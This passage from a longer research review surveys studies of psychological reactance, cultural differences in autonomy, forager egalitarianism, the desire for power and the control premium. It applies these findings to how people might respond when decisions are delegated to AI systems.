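Iyengar and Lepper varied who made the choice, while the cross-national studies asked whether people endorsed what they were doing, so the two sets of findings are compatible. An Asian-American child who takes her mother's choice as her own is still autonomous, even though she didn't make the choice. Bao and Lam think this happened in Hong Kong, but that is a guess, because they did not measure endorsement in the choice experiments.

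The universality of autonomy in this sense is also weaker evidence for the hardwired claim than it may seem. The index counts enjoyment double, and pupils who enjoy their work probably try harder at it anywhere. The data are also correlations between self-reports from the same people, and contented people may find it easier to endorse whatever they do. Chirkov himself calls autonomy a universal human capability that emerges through meaningful interaction with others, and people can have a capability without resenting every restriction on it.

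### My freedom and our freedom

Reactance is more direct evidence of resentment than motivation is. *Let your preference be your guide* (Savani, Markus and Conner, 2008) reports six studies comparing how middle-class Indians and North Americans choose. According to *Culture, self and the emergence of reactance* (Jonas, Graupmann and colleagues, 2009), the Indians in these studies showed less reactance when the researchers restricted a choice among attractive pens.

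Jonas and colleagues suspected that such experiments threatened the wrong kind of freedom, because people who define themselves through their groups might care less about a personal choice and more about one that belongs to the group. They asked 105 students in Britain to imagine that either an acquaintance at work wanted to borrow the student's own company car for a week, or a branch office in another city wanted the company cars that all the staff shared. A later study put similar requests about parking to 91 students in Los Angeles, with either a fellow student asking for a personal permit or a car firm asking for a whole car park. The table gives average reactance on a scale from 1 to 10.

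| Students | Personal freedom threatened | Shared freedom threatened |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europeans in Britain | 6.54 | 5.89 |
| East Asians in Britain | 5.38 | 6.08 |
| European Americans in Los Angeles | 6.11 | 5.75 |
| Asian and Latin Americans in Los Angeles | 4.81 | 6.61 |

In both studies, the students from more collectivist backgrounds minded the personal threat less than the others did, and the shared threat about as much or slightly more. The Asian and Latin Americans were also much less willing to grant the shared request (rated 4.33) than the personal one (7.32).

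But the two requests differ in more than whose freedom is at stake. The personal request comes from someone the student knows who needs help, while the shared one comes from outsiders and would take away her own parking space along with everyone else's. A student who would rather help a classmate than a car firm would give the same answers even if she didn't care about collective freedom.

Jonas and colleagues recognised that a sense of obligation might explain part of the result, and some of their other scenarios avoid it. When students in Chicago imagined a ban on fluoride toothpaste, the European Americans scored 6.27 and the Asian Americans 5.71. In Taiwan, 41 students imagined a ban on pearl milk tea, which people buy in single cups and in flavours they choose, and the more individualist students showed more reactance (a correlation of 0.33). Another 40 students imagined a ban on green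 tea, which families share from a pot, and in this group the more collectivist students showed more reactance (0.38). The samples are small and all the scenarios were imaginary, but the tea results are hard to explain by politeness to an acquaintance.

The results bear on whether people feel a loss to their group as their own. Students of every background reported some reactance on behalf of a workplace or a campus. This may not extend to a group as large as a nation of forty million, or to losing a vote, which none of these students did. Reactance may also depend on who takes the freedom away. *Reactance, the self, and its group* (2012) proposes that collectivists guard their group's freedom mainly against outsiders, while individualists guard their own freedom even within the group. If so, collectivists should object more to an AI system that a foreign company runs for their government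 than to one built at home.

Reactance depends on people's experience as well as on culture in this broad sense. Ng et al. (2019) compared how Iranians and Canadians reacted to social media censorship. Iranians reacted more strongly than Canadians when the threat came from the government, but not when it came from a student. Experience of censorship accounted for the difference, rather than whether people saw themselves as independent or as part of a group. People seem to learn which threats to take seriously. Reactance theory allows for this even if the anger itself is innate.

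### Adjusting oneself to the world

People who lack control can also stop wanting what they cannot get. In *Standing Out and Standing In* (1984), John Weisz, Fred Rothbaum and Thomas Blackburn distinguished primary control, in which people change their circumstances to suit themselves, from secondary control, in which they adjust themselves to their circumstances. They argued that Americans put more weight on primary control and the Japanese on secondary control, drawing examples from child-rearing, religion, work and psychotherapy. For example, Morita therapy, which began in Japan, teaches anxious patients to accept their symptoms and get on with life, whereas an American therapist might try to remove them. People can also exercise secondary control vicariously, by attaching themselves to somebody powerful and sharing in that person's success.

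Secondary control changes a person's response to an outcome but not the outcome itself, so it is not control in the strict sense. The Japanese psychologist Hiroshi Azuma objected in the same journal that the category groups together different things. It could include someone who yields because she trusts the decision-maker and someone who yields because resistance is hopeless, and the second person is much closer to Seligman and Maier's dogs. Weisz and colleagues also compared customs and ideals, which do not show how much individual Japanese people mind losing a decision. An experiment in France and Japan has since measured how much people will pay to keep control of a decision.

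### Foragers who refuse to be ruled

Americans and Japanese people both grow up in states, with schools, employers and police. If an aversion to losing control evolved, it did so mostly among people who had none of these, because humans lived by hunting and gathering for over 99 per cent of their history (Apicella, Azevedo and colleagues, 2014, *Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect*). Many recent foragers have lived in small mobile bands without chiefs who could give orders, which is surprising because chimpanzees, our close relatives, live in steep hierarchies.

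Some anthropologists explained the equality of small-scale societies by circumstances, such as the difficulty of hoarding wealth when always moving. Christopher Boehm thought that people enforced it deliberately. For *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993), he collected ethnographic reports on 48 such societies, from foraging bands to settled tribes, to see how ordinary members responded to somebody who grew too bossy. They began with criticism and ridicule. If these failed, they ignored the person's orders, deposed him or moved away without him, and in extreme cases they expelled or killed him. Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the weak combine to dominate the strong.

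The anthropologist Richard Lee experienced the mild end of this scale among the !Kung of the Kalahari. He bought a huge ox for a Christmas feast, and everyone told him it was a bag of bones. They later explained that they treat successful hunters the same way, because a man who kills much meat may come to think of himself as a chief. Lee also described a !Kung community that joined together to kill a man who had murdered several people. Cases like this one may not support Boehm's argument, because people who kill a murderer are protecting their lives and would have reason to do so even if they did not mind taking orders.

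In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), Boehm inferred that humans and the other African apes inherited from a common ancestor tendencies to dominate, to submit and to resent being dominated. Low-ranking chimpanzees submit to the dominant male but sometimes gang up on him, which suggests that they dislike their position. In his account, weapons and language then made it much easier for human subordinates to unite, so they could successfully resist domination.

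Boehm's account is the closest anthropology comes to a hardwired resentment of losing control. However, the people in his account resent a would-be master, and they also inherit a readiness to submit. On this theory, we would expect people to be angry at a ministry that used an AI system to push them around, but not at a navigation app.

Boehm relied on what ethnographers happened to notice and write down. Their reports can show that such sanctions occur on several continents, but not how common they are. The sanctions also do not prove an innate emotion. A bully who takes the best meat makes everyone else worse off, so sensible people would unite against him even if they felt no resentment.

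Some foraging societies were hierarchical. Peoples of the Pacific Northwest coast of North America lived on salmon and other wild foods and had hereditary nobles and slaves. The Calusa of Florida, who lived mainly by fishing, had a king who collected tribute. Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki argue in *Human Social Organization during the Late Pleistocene* (2022) that such societies may be much older than anthropologists have assumed, since early humans also had access to rich coasts and rivers. Boehm regarded mobile bands as the better guide to the past and settled, food-storing foragers as a late development. There is too little archaeological evidence to decide between these views.

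A hierarchical society does not refute Boehm's theory, because he holds that humans can submit as well as rebel. But this makes the theory hard to test, since both revolt and obedience fit it. To be testable, it has to specify in advance when people will do which. Boehm's best answer is that they resist when they can combine against the ruler without suffering too much for it. Slaves on the Northwest coast could rarely do so.

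### Deference to the skilled

Even egalitarian foragers follow some people more than others. In *The Evolution of Prestige* (2001), Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White separate dominance, which rests on force or the threat of it, from prestige, which people grant freely. They explain prestige as a product of learning. A young hunter does better if he copies the best hunter in the band, but he has to get close enough to watch. He therefore praises the expert, does him favours and defers to his opinions in return for being allowed to watch. Natural selection would favour people who admired the skilled and enjoyed their company. People also avoid the eye of a man they fear, but they watch and seek out a man they admire.

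If Henrich and Gil-White are right, humans have an evolved willingness to let others guide them, alongside any resentment of being dominated. The same forager may follow a skilled tracker all day and mock him in the evening when he starts giving orders in camp. The forager objects to the tracker's attempt to command him, and he can stop following the tracker whenever he likes.

Prestige might help explain why some survey respondents would rather have neutral experts than politicians make decisions. It is less clear whether this explanation extends to machines. In Henrich and Gil-White's account, people defer to prestigious individuals in order to learn from them, but a citizen learns nothing by deferring to an AI system that sets her tax rate. People who defer to an expert on one subject also tend to defer to that expert on others, so a system admired for its diagnoses might gain unexamined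 influence over budgets.

### Ownership among the Hadza

To test whether loss aversion is part of human nature, Apicella and colleagues studied the Hadza, who hunt and gather around Lake Eyasi in northern Tanzania. The Hadza have no formal hierarchy, make decisions as a group and share nearly all their food. If someone has two knives, others will demand the spare.

The researchers looked for the endowment effect that the capuchins had shown. They gave each of 91 adults a packet of biscuits and offered to swap it for another kind, then did the same with lighters. Because they assigned the items at random, about half of the participants should have received the one they liked less and traded it. Loss-averse people would trade less often. Someone with a loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25 would give up a lighter only if the other one felt worth more than 2.25 times as much.

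Hadza in remote camps traded 53 per cent of the time, which is not statistically different from half. Hadza who lived near the village of Mangola, where tourists visit and buy bows and arrows, traded only 25 per cent. Apicella and colleagues doubt that this is because people attached to their possessions had moved towards the village. Only 3.8 per cent of the social ties they examined ran between the camps near Mangola and those across the lake, so not many people can have moved between them.

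Apicella, Azevedo and colleagues (2013) explain in *Online Appendix to Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect* that the items were part of a set of farewell gifts, and Hadza who deal with tourists might have felt ruder handing a gift back. To reduce this problem, the researchers tossed a coin for some participants and let them decide before anyone handed them anything. The difference between the regions shrank but remained. The researchers also warn against crediting it to trade alone, because Hadza near Mangola had also met new goods, paid work and Western visitors.

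This result makes it harder to treat loss aversion as an innate cause of resistance to delegation. If the endowment effect comes from loss aversion, then the isolated Hadza either lack loss aversion or do not apply it to biscuits and lighters. Apicella and colleagues suggest that the capuchins that demanded extra to part with their food may have acquired the habit in laboratories that trained them to trade. Alternatively, the tendency may be ancient, and the Hadza's habit of sharing may suppress it. Or the endowment effect may come from a fear of getting a bad price, which people without prices would have little reason to feel. In that case, the study is not evidence for or against loss aversion.

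Nobody has tested whether the Hadza would trade decision rights, and a person who readily trades a lighter can still object fiercely to being told where to camp. The foragers Boehm describes seem to be like this, caring little about property but a great deal about who gives orders. People who live with markets, money and AI systems may well be loss-averse about their decisions, wherever they acquired the tendency.

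### Whose control, and over what

None of these studies found a society whose members gave up control without distress. The Asian-American children came closest, since they accepted their mothers' choice of puzzle, but they minded when a stranger chose for them. Societies differ widely in whether people defend the individual's control, the family's or the group's, and in what they want control over, from a brand of tea to a place in camp. People more consistently dislike having outsiders or would-be masters impose decisions on them, although the evidence for this comes from a few experiments with students and children and from ethnographies that may not be typical. A new AI system starts as an outsider almost everywhere, and people may see those who run it as masters.

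## Experiments that remove a choice or a position of power

The evidence from different cultures suggests that people mind some losses of control much more than others. Psychologists have taken choices away from volunteers to find out which conditions provoke anger. Most have worked from Jack Brehm's 1966 theory of reactance. *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026) describes the four steps into which researchers divide it.

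For reactance to occur, a person must believe that she has a freedom, meaning that she knows about it and feels able to use it. When something such as a ban eliminates that freedom, or something such as pressure from other people threatens it, she enters a state of arousal, which is the reactance. She then tries to restore the freedom. She may do the forbidden thing, encourage other people to do it or turn on whoever is responsible, and she often finds the thing more attractive than before.

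If a council lets an AI system decide planning applications and stops interviewing applicants, an applicant who expected to argue her case in person loses a freedom. She may respond by demanding a hearing, urging her neighbours to do the same, or accusing the council of corruption.

Brehm expected more reactance when the freedom matters more, the threat to it is greater, a larger share of a person's freedoms is at stake, or nothing else would meet the same need. The evidence is uneven. Several studies have found that harsher threats produce more reactance, and that people resist more when they can tell someone is trying to persuade them. Rosenberg and colleagues cite one study that supports Brehm's prediction about the share of freedoms at stake and one that does not. A favour can also provoke reactance if the recipient feels pressed to return it.

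If people try to restore a freedom and fail, they may stop feeling reactance and feel defeated instead, much as in learned helplessness. The theory therefore predicts resistance followed by resignation rather than a permanent grievance.

According to the review *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, reactance theory assumes that humans have an innate desire for autonomy and independence. Experiments with adults can show when people resent a loss, and how much, but they cannot test whether the desire is innate, because adults have had years to learn the consequences of losing an option.

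### Wanting what is no longer on offer

Brehm, Stires and colleagues (1966) reported the best-known early experiment in *The attractiveness of an eliminated choice alternative*. According to *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012), participants were to choose a record as a gift, but some then learned that they could not have a particular record. These participants rated that record as much more desirable.

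The music had not changed, so the withdrawal must have caused the higher rating, but not necessarily through resentment. Participants might have guessed that the record was unavailable because it was popular. They also lost only one option and still made the decision, whereas someone who hands a decision to an AI system may lose the whole choice.

A 1974 experiment by Andreoli and colleagues came closer to removing a decision, although they measured the reactions of observers rather than of the person who lost it. *Understanding Psychological Reactance* (Steindl, Jonas and colleagues, 2015) reports that women who watched an actor being shut out of a decision then rated the topics under discussion as more attractive than did women who saw no such restriction. Psychologists call this vicarious reactance. It suggests that people might resent an automated welfare office even if they never claim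 benefits.

Reacting on someone else's behalf seems to take more thought. In later experiments, volunteers' heart rates rose at once when they faced a restriction themselves, but only after a delay when they saw it imposed on another person. Memorising a seven-digit number weakened this vicarious reactance, presumably because it used up attention. Thinking about the nicest day of last summer weakened only the reactance people felt for themselves. People who are busy with other things may therefore not get angry about what an AI system does to a minority.

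The reasons for a restriction also affect when people react to it. Volunteers imagined that they could not visit a flat they might have wanted to rent. Their heart rates rose immediately if the restriction seemed improper, and later if they received reasons for it. A government that gives good reasons for using an AI system may therefore delay people's reaction without preventing it, although a faster heart rate does not show that people would oppose the system politically.

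Psychologists still disagree about why forbidding something makes it more attractive. In *Rebels for a Reason*, Schumpe and Leander (2025) suggest that when an action harms one goal, it comes to seem especially useful for another. For example, the worse ice cream seems for a diet, the more enjoyable it seems. On this account, a forbidden act seems better suited to its purpose because it conflicts with the goal of obeying the rules.

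If Schumpe and Leander are right, the process behind reactance also operates in dieting and risky behaviour, so it is not specific to control. They still treat autonomy as one of the basic needs that reactance can serve. They also predict that people will react less if they have another way to reach the same goal. The planning applicant might mind losing her interview less if she could put her case in writing.

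Rosenberg and colleagues cite research from 1989 which found that underage American college students drank more after the legal drinking age rose from 18 to 21. The students actually lost a freedom they valued, but the ban was not randomly assigned, so other changes in student life could have contributed to the increase.

### How large the effect is

In most recent experiments, researchers threaten a freedom only with words. Some volunteers read a message that tells them what they "must" do, others read a milder version with words such as "perhaps", and both groups report how angry they feel. Many researchers also count the critical thoughts that volunteers write down, because the usual measure of reactance combines these with anger.

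*Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) reports meta-analyses of 146 effects from 33 studies, led by Jingyuan Shi and Zixi Li of Hong Kong Baptist University. It appeared in the January 2026 issue of *Human Communication Research*. Forceful language increased reactance (r = .20, 53 effects), anger (r = .21, 28 effects) and negative thoughts (r = .17, 25 effects). Whether a message stressed gains or losses made no significant difference.

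These effects are small. Squaring .20 gives .04, so the wording accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in reactance. With two groups of equal size, the difference between their averages, in standard deviations, is

d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.40 / 0.98 ≈ 0.41

If reactance is normally distributed, a randomly chosen reader of the forceful message will show more reactance than a randomly chosen reader of the mild one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if forcefulness had no effect.

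The effect on behaviour is probably smaller still. Anger correlated with persuasion at −.23. If forceful wording affected persuasion only by making people angry, the correlation between wording and persuasion would be .21 × −.23, or about −.05. Wording would then explain less than a quarter of 1 per cent of the differences in how persuaded people were.

In the pooled correlations, angrier readers were less persuaded, but they may simply have ignored the advice. The correlations therefore do not establish the claim in *Ditch the directives*, Hong Kong Baptist University's press release about the research, that forceful language drives audiences to do the exact opposite of what a message requests. *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives* (Rode, Dent and Ditto, 2022) draws the same distinction. It found that telling conservatives about the scientific consensus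 on climate change may cause reactance, but found no meta-analytic evidence that such messages backfire.

An average can also hide large differences between people. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pooled studies of health messages, with 10,658 participants in total. The findings broadly agree with the theory, but effects varied significantly between studies, partly because of the type of sample and the participants' age and gender. Rosenberg and colleagues also describe an experiment in which some people read that COVID-19 vaccination was mandatory and others that it was voluntary. The mandatory version produced more reactance only in people who already had a strong tendency toward it. Critics doubt that questionnaires measure this tendency well, but if the result is right, a minority of citizens might account for most of the anger at an AI system.

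Wording in a message is a weak stand-in for losing real power. Someone who dislikes a leaflet telling her she must exercise can throw it away and lose nothing. A planning officer whose decisions go to an AI system loses something real, so the pooled figures may greatly understate her anger. Hong Kong Baptist University also reports that reactance is stronger when messages concern things people do repeatedly. Officers decide cases every day, while citizens vote every few years, so officials may resent the handover more than the public does.

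### Resisting what can still be stopped

The message experiments could also overstate the anger, because people often come to accept what they cannot change. Psychologists call this rationalisation, and Laurin and colleagues set out to reconcile it with reactance, the opposite tendency. They suspected that people fight a restriction while they might still escape it, and talk themselves into accepting it once it is certain.

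They first tested this with 76 undergraduates, who all read that lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group read nothing more. A second group read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. The third group read that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would.

Students who thought the lower speed limits were certain viewed them more favourably than the control group did (a standardised effect of 0.26). Those who thought the limits might not take effect viewed them less favourably (−0.18), although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The effects came from students who drove often (0.41 and −0.40). Students who rarely drove showed neither reactance nor rationalisation, presumably because they had little to lose.

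Another possible explanation was that the students assumed a law certain to pass must be a good one, and a law still facing a vote must have serious critics. In a further experiment to test this, 258 US residents read about a ban on using a phone while driving, planned for either the United States or India. The hints about the quality of the law were the same for both countries, but only the American ban would affect the participants.

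Participants who thought a ban on phoning while driving was certain at home in the United States rated phoning while driving as less important to them than those who read about the same ban in India. Those who thought the American ban might still fail rated phoning while driving as more important, and it made little difference whether the chance of failure was reasonable or quite small. In the control condition, where nobody read about a ban, the country made no difference.

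These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that humans are hardwired to resent losing control. If the loss itself caused the resentment, a certain loss should anger people at least as much as a possible one. In the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They're Stuck With*, Laurin said that fighting a restriction one cannot change is pointless, but that if one might beat it, wanting the restricted thing more provides the motivation to fight. Such a response could still be innate, but it would serve to defend freedoms worth defending and would stop when defence became hopeless.

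Schumpe and Leander point out that Brehm's later general theory of motivation predicts much the same thing. According to that theory, people put in little effort when a goal is very easy or impossible, and most when it is difficult but within reach. The record experiment is also consistent with this, because the loss was not final. A participant who could not have the record as a gift could still buy it.

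However, Laurin and colleagues had only about 25 people in each group in the speed-limit experiment and about 32 in the phone experiment. They also measured attitudes straight after people read a short text, whereas a real law gives people months to get angry or organise. They accept that some restrictions may be too sudden or abhorrent for anyone to rationalise, and give the example of a government announcing that it will arrange all marriages. Some people may see AI rule the same way.

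A follow-up by Laurin, Kay and colleagues, *Response to restrictive policies* (2013), found that people favoured restrictive policies when nothing drew their attention to the restriction, or when something did but they were mentally taxed. This supports the idea that people can readily accept restrictions. But the follow-up came from the same group and varied attention instead of certainty, so it does not independently replicate the earlier result.

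If the result holds outside the laboratory, opposition to an AI system should peak while it is unclear whether the system will go ahead. It should fall once the system is certain to go ahead, and return if a court case or an election gives opponents new hope. Laurin and colleagues suggested something similar about the Middle East uprisings of the time. Citizens, they argued, rationalise the actions of a regime that seems permanent, but may turn against it when they see similar regimes fall.

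If Laurin and colleagues are right, opposition to an AI system should begin to fall as soon as the decision to adopt it is final, before anyone has used it. Opinion polls taken between the final vote and the launch could test this, although they would not show whether people had changed their minds or merely given up hope. A fall in opposition after the launch would not be enough to confirm the explanation, because by then people could have learned from good results or come to see the new arrangement as normal.

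The prediction also complicates the case for making a handover reversible. A right to take a decision back should reduce reactance, but it also leaves the outcome open, and people in these experiments resisted most when the outcome was open. The effect probably depends on how soon people can use that right. A patient who can overrule an AI system's recommendation on the spot has lost very little, while a town that must wait two years for a review has lost its decision for now and has good reason to keep campaigning.

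### What people want from power

Reactance experiments mostly concern control over one's own life. A manager or minister who hands decisions to an AI system may also lose power over other people, and she may not miss it for the same reasons. A position of power offers both influence over others and freedom from their influence. Lammers, Stoker and colleagues (2016), in *To Have Control Over or to Be Free From Others?*, investigated which of these two benefits people want.

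In nine studies across Europe, the United States and India, people who experienced power as autonomy had a stronger desire for it, while experiencing it as influence over others did not predict that desire. Gaining autonomy also satisfied people's wish for power, but gaining influence did not. If this is right, a benefits officer should not much mind an AI system that takes over her decisions about claimants but leaves her free to organise her own work. She should mind far more if the system also controls how she spends her day.

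This assumes that people can lose influence and keep their autonomy. Leach, Weick and Lammers (2017), in *Does influence beget autonomy?*, combined data from two samples, of 298 and 498 people. People who lacked autonomy also tended to lack influence over others, but the reverse was not true. High influence was not associated with high autonomy either. These results suggest that people can have autonomy without much influence, but because the data are correlational, they do not show what happens when a person loses influence.

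*The Allures of Power*, a working paper by Gidseg (2025), reports evidence that many people value power over others for its own sake. Pikulina and Tergiman had earlier found that some people would pay for the right to set another participant's earnings, although this right brought them no money. Gidseg let people choose how much of this power to buy.

Two players each start with $12.30, and one of them can spend s dollars, up to $2, on power over the other's earnings. She may then change those earnings by any amount y, within the limits

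−d · s ≤ y ≤ u · s

where d and u set how far each dollar lets her lower or raise them. Suppose both are 4. If she spends $1, she can set her partner's earnings anywhere from $8.30 to $16.30. If all she wants is to give him an extra $2, she needs to spend only 50 cents, and the other 50 cents buys options that she never uses. Her own earnings depend only on what she spends, so buying power cannot protect her from anybody.

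Many participants bought more power than they used. Many also spent just as much in a version of the game where they could change only their partner's points, which were worth nothing. Spending did not depend on whether the partner knew who held the power, so a desire for recognition does not seem to explain it. Gidseg concludes that people like having options over what happens to others.

Wanting power over others was common in this experiment, but few participants used it cruelly. About 28 per cent never reduced their partner's earnings when they bought power, 10 per cent never increased them, and 37 per cent did each at least once. The remaining 24 per cent bought power at most once.

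These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that people want power only for the autonomy it brings. But the players had little to do except decide whether to spend up to $2, and some may have bought power because using it was more interesting than doing nothing. Boredom may also explain the spending on worthless points. Someone who pays a dollar to change another person's score might still willingly give up real authority, particularly if it comes with responsibility and paperwork.

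The game also gives people power for only a few minutes, and someone who has held power for years may react differently to losing it. In a review of research on power, Guinote describes how it makes people want things more eagerly and pursue them more vigorously. Reactance is also a drive to act, so a manager who has just lost her authority may fight harder than a junior colleague who never had any. If she responds as the drivers did, she should fight hardest while her position is insecure, and less once she has lost it for good. The power and speed-limit experiments make these predictions plausible but do not test them.

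### Wanting someone else to take charge

People who feel powerless may also want a stronger authority over them. Aaron Kay, one of the psychologists behind the speed-limit experiment, proposed this with colleagues in 2008 as compensatory control theory. They argued that people who lack control take comfort in believing that something outside them, such as God or a strong government, is in control. If they are right, losing control could make some people more willing to accept an AI authority, provided it seemed to bring order.

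In a typical experiment, volunteers recall a time when they had no control over events and then answer questions about their beliefs. *Does Perceived Lack of Control Lead to Conspiracy Theory Beliefs?* describes a finding by Kay that threatening people's sense of control strengthened their belief in God when the researchers described God as controlling, but not when they described him as a creator. That fits the theory, because a creator who no longer intervenes provides no order.

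Other researchers have had trouble repeating such results. Hoogeveen and colleagues tried to replicate the finding about God in a registered report, a format in which a journal reviews the study plan before the researchers collect data. *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?* reports that belief in a controlling God did not rise after the threat to control in their study. Van Elk and Lodder ran seven experiments on related beliefs, including magical thinking and conspiracy theories, and found none of the predicted effects. A meta-analysis of studies on conspiracy beliefs found a small, non-significant effect.

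Most of these attempts either threatened control in a different way or measured a different belief, so they do not refute each original finding. The study by Hoogeveen and colleagues was an exception, which makes its negative result the most damaging. According to *Proximate and ultimate causes of supernatural beliefs*, it also found that Americans who felt less control over their lives in general believed more strongly in a controlling God, as the theory predicts, but the Dutch participants showed no such association. The American result is only a correlation, and poverty or a religious upbringing might explain it.

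An experiment on reactance by Rosenberg and colleagues gives the general idea some indirect support. They report that a controlling message provoked the most reactance in people who felt safe and certain beforehand. People who felt uncertain reacted no more to a controlling message than to a supportive one. A secure population might therefore resist an AI authority that the same people would tolerate in a crisis. But tolerating an authority is a weaker response than wanting one, and experiments that tried to make people want one have mostly failed.

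It is also doubtful that recalling a bad memory makes people feel powerless. A volunteer who remembers a missed flight may have full control of her life when she fills in the questionnaire. The failed replications are therefore weak evidence about people who have actually lost their jobs, savings or say in how they are governed.

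## Experiments that put a price on keeping a decision

In most of the reactance experiments, volunteers said how angry they were or how much they wanted what they could not have, and saying so cost them no money. Economists have measured how much money people will give up to keep a decision, a sum they call the control premium.

A refusal to delegate is not by itself evidence of a control premium. In 1998 the drug companies Glaxo Wellcome and SmithKline Beecham abandoned what would have been the largest merger up to that time. According to Bartling and colleagues, their top executives could not agree on who would decide what in the new company. The firms merged two years later, after SmithKline Beecham's chief executive retired. The executives may have valued control for its own sake, but each side may instead have thought it would run the company better, distrusted the other, or disliked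 the risk of not knowing what the other would do.

Suppose a manager thinks her own choice has a 70 per cent chance of earning $100 and her deputy's has a 60 per cent chance. She expects to earn $70 on average by keeping the decision and $60 by delegating it, so she keeps it even if she does not care who decides. If her real chance of success is only 50 per cent, keeping the decision costs her $10 on average. An observer who knew the real chances but not her beliefs would mistake this loss from overconfidence for a control premium.

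### How to find the price

Bartling and colleagues designed their experiment so that they did not need to know what participants believed. One participant, the "principal", started with the right to run a project and could pass that right to another, the "agent". Whoever ran the project chose between two versions of it, one usually better for the principal and the other for the agent. That person also chose a number from 0 to 100, called "effort", which was the percentage chance that the project would succeed, and higher numbers cost more.

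In one of the ten games, a successful project paid the principal 220 points in her preferred version and 190 in the agent's. A failure paid her 100. An effort of E cost 0.01 × E² points, which only the person in charge had to pay. If the principal kept the decision, her expected payoff was therefore

100 + 120 × (E / 100) − 0.01 × E²

If the principal kept the decision, her expected earnings were highest at an effort of 60, which gave her 100 + 72 − 36 = 136. If she delegated, she paid nothing for effort and could expect 100 + 90 × (e / 100), where e is the agent's effort. This also equals 136 when e is 40. A principal who cared only about her expected earnings would therefore delegate to an agent who chose more than 40 and refuse to delegate to one who chose less.

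The researchers asked each principal for the lowest effort by the agent at which she would delegate. The agent committed to an effort without knowing her minimum, and he got the decision only if his effort reached it. A principal had no reason to misstate her minimum, because setting it too high could leave her with a decision she would rather delegate, and setting it too low could give away one she would rather keep. Her guess about the agent's effort should not affect her answer either, because the minimum determines whether she delegates at each effort he might choose.

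Suppose she asks for 55 instead of 40. Delegating to an agent who chooses 55 would bring her an expected 149.5 points, but she treats this as no better than the 136 she can expect by deciding herself. She seems to be giving up 13.5 points for control, but she may instead dislike the risk in one of the two options or care about what the agent earns.

The second part of the experiment dealt with these possibilities. The researchers turned each principal's choices into pairs of lotteries. The control lottery had the chances and payoffs she would have faced by keeping the decision, and the delegation lottery had those she would have faced if the agent had exactly met her minimum. She then saw all 20 lotteries in random order, with no mention of the earlier game and no decision to keep or delegate.

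For each lottery, she named the smallest certain sum that she would accept instead of playing. The computer then made a random offer. She received the offer if it was at least as high as her figure, and otherwise she played the lottery, so it paid her to be honest. Her attitude to risk and her concern for the other player should affect these valuations just as they affected her choice of minimum. The remaining difference is the control premium:

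control premium = value of the delegation lottery − value of the control lottery

For example, she might value the control lottery at 100 without the right to decide, and the delegation lottery at 116.7. In the game, where the control lottery came with that right, she treated the two as equally good, so the right must have been worth 16.7 to her. Bartling and colleagues found that their 69 principals in Zurich valued the delegation lotteries, on average, 16.7 per cent more than the control lotteries.

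### How far to trust the figure

About 83 per cent of the principals put a positive value on deciding, and the average value was positive in all ten games. When the researchers doubled all the payoffs and costs, this value roughly doubled too, which suggests that people were not just paying a small fixed sum for the fun of taking part. But participants took home about $80 on average, so we cannot infer from this result what a minister would give up to keep control of a national budget.

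Distrust is a poor explanation, because the premium was larger when the two players' interests were closely or perfectly aligned than when they diverged. In two of the games, both versions of the project paid the same, so the agent could not favour himself by choosing one over the other. *Taking a Load Off* (Korting 2019) puts the premium in these games at 18 to 26 per cent. An illusion of control does not explain it either, because when the researchers let participants pay to roll the dice that settled their own results, 91 per cent of the principals would pay nothing.

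The size of the premium is less certain. It shrinks to 7.1 per cent if we compare the average payoffs of the two lotteries and ignore the sums that people named, and it is then no longer statistically significant in one of the two games without a conflict of interest. Principals who valued control highly in one game tended to do so in others, but the correlation was only moderate.

The experiment also cannot rule out that participants kept decisions out of learned habit. They played ten rounds but saw no results until the end, so they could not learn along the way that keeping decisions was costing them money. The researchers did not measure resentment either, and a person can pay to keep a decision without being angry at whoever would otherwise make it.

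### Paying knowingly

David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler (2014) used a simpler task in *The Control Premium*. Participants chose whether to bet on themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. To account for overconfidence, the researchers asked participants how likely they thought each was to succeed. Based on those estimates, participants would have maximised their expected earnings by betting on themselves in 56 per cent of decisions, but they did so in 65 per cent.

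Owens and colleagues put the premium at 8 to 15 per cent of expected earnings, but Korting points out that they found it only where participants thought they and their partners had similar chances of being right. Participants who thought the partner was much more likely to be right bet on the partner about as often as a person interested only in money would. This suggests that people who prefer to decide for themselves could still be willing to delegate to a clearly superior AI.

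The method depends on people reporting their beliefs accurately. A participant who is sure of her answer but modestly reports a 60 per cent chance of being right will seem to be paying for control. Freundt, Herz and Kopp warn more generally in *Choosing (not) to choose* (2026) that when researchers treat whatever they cannot otherwise explain as a preference for control, they may be counting errors in their other measurements as part of that preference.

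In *The intrinsic value of choice*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017) found that volunteers kept decisions for themselves more often than would have maximised their earnings, whether they stood to gain or lose money. The researchers had asked them how good they thought they were at the task, and overconfidence did not explain the result. The volunteers seemed to know that they were giving up money. If so, telling people how well a delegate performs will not always persuade them to use it, because some already know and still prefer to decide for themselves.

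### What people are paying for

A principal who keeps a decision avoids being subject to somebody else's choice, has power over the agent's earnings, and gets to carry out her own decision. In *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) call the first motive independence and the third self-reliance. To separate the three motives, they repeated the Zurich experiment in France and Japan with three kinds of agent.

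Some principals faced a person, as before. Others faced a simple computer program that represented nobody, so they had no power over another person and nobody had power over them. The rest faced a program that decided on behalf of a person who had no say. These principals could affect that person's earnings, but no other person's decision could affect their own. The table shows the average premium in points for the 274 principals in the analysis, adjusted for differences such as gender and loss aversion.

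| Who or what would take over | France | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 41.3 | 19.3 |
| A program with nobody behind it | 36.5 | 40.9 |
| A program acting for a person | 42.4 | 31.4 |

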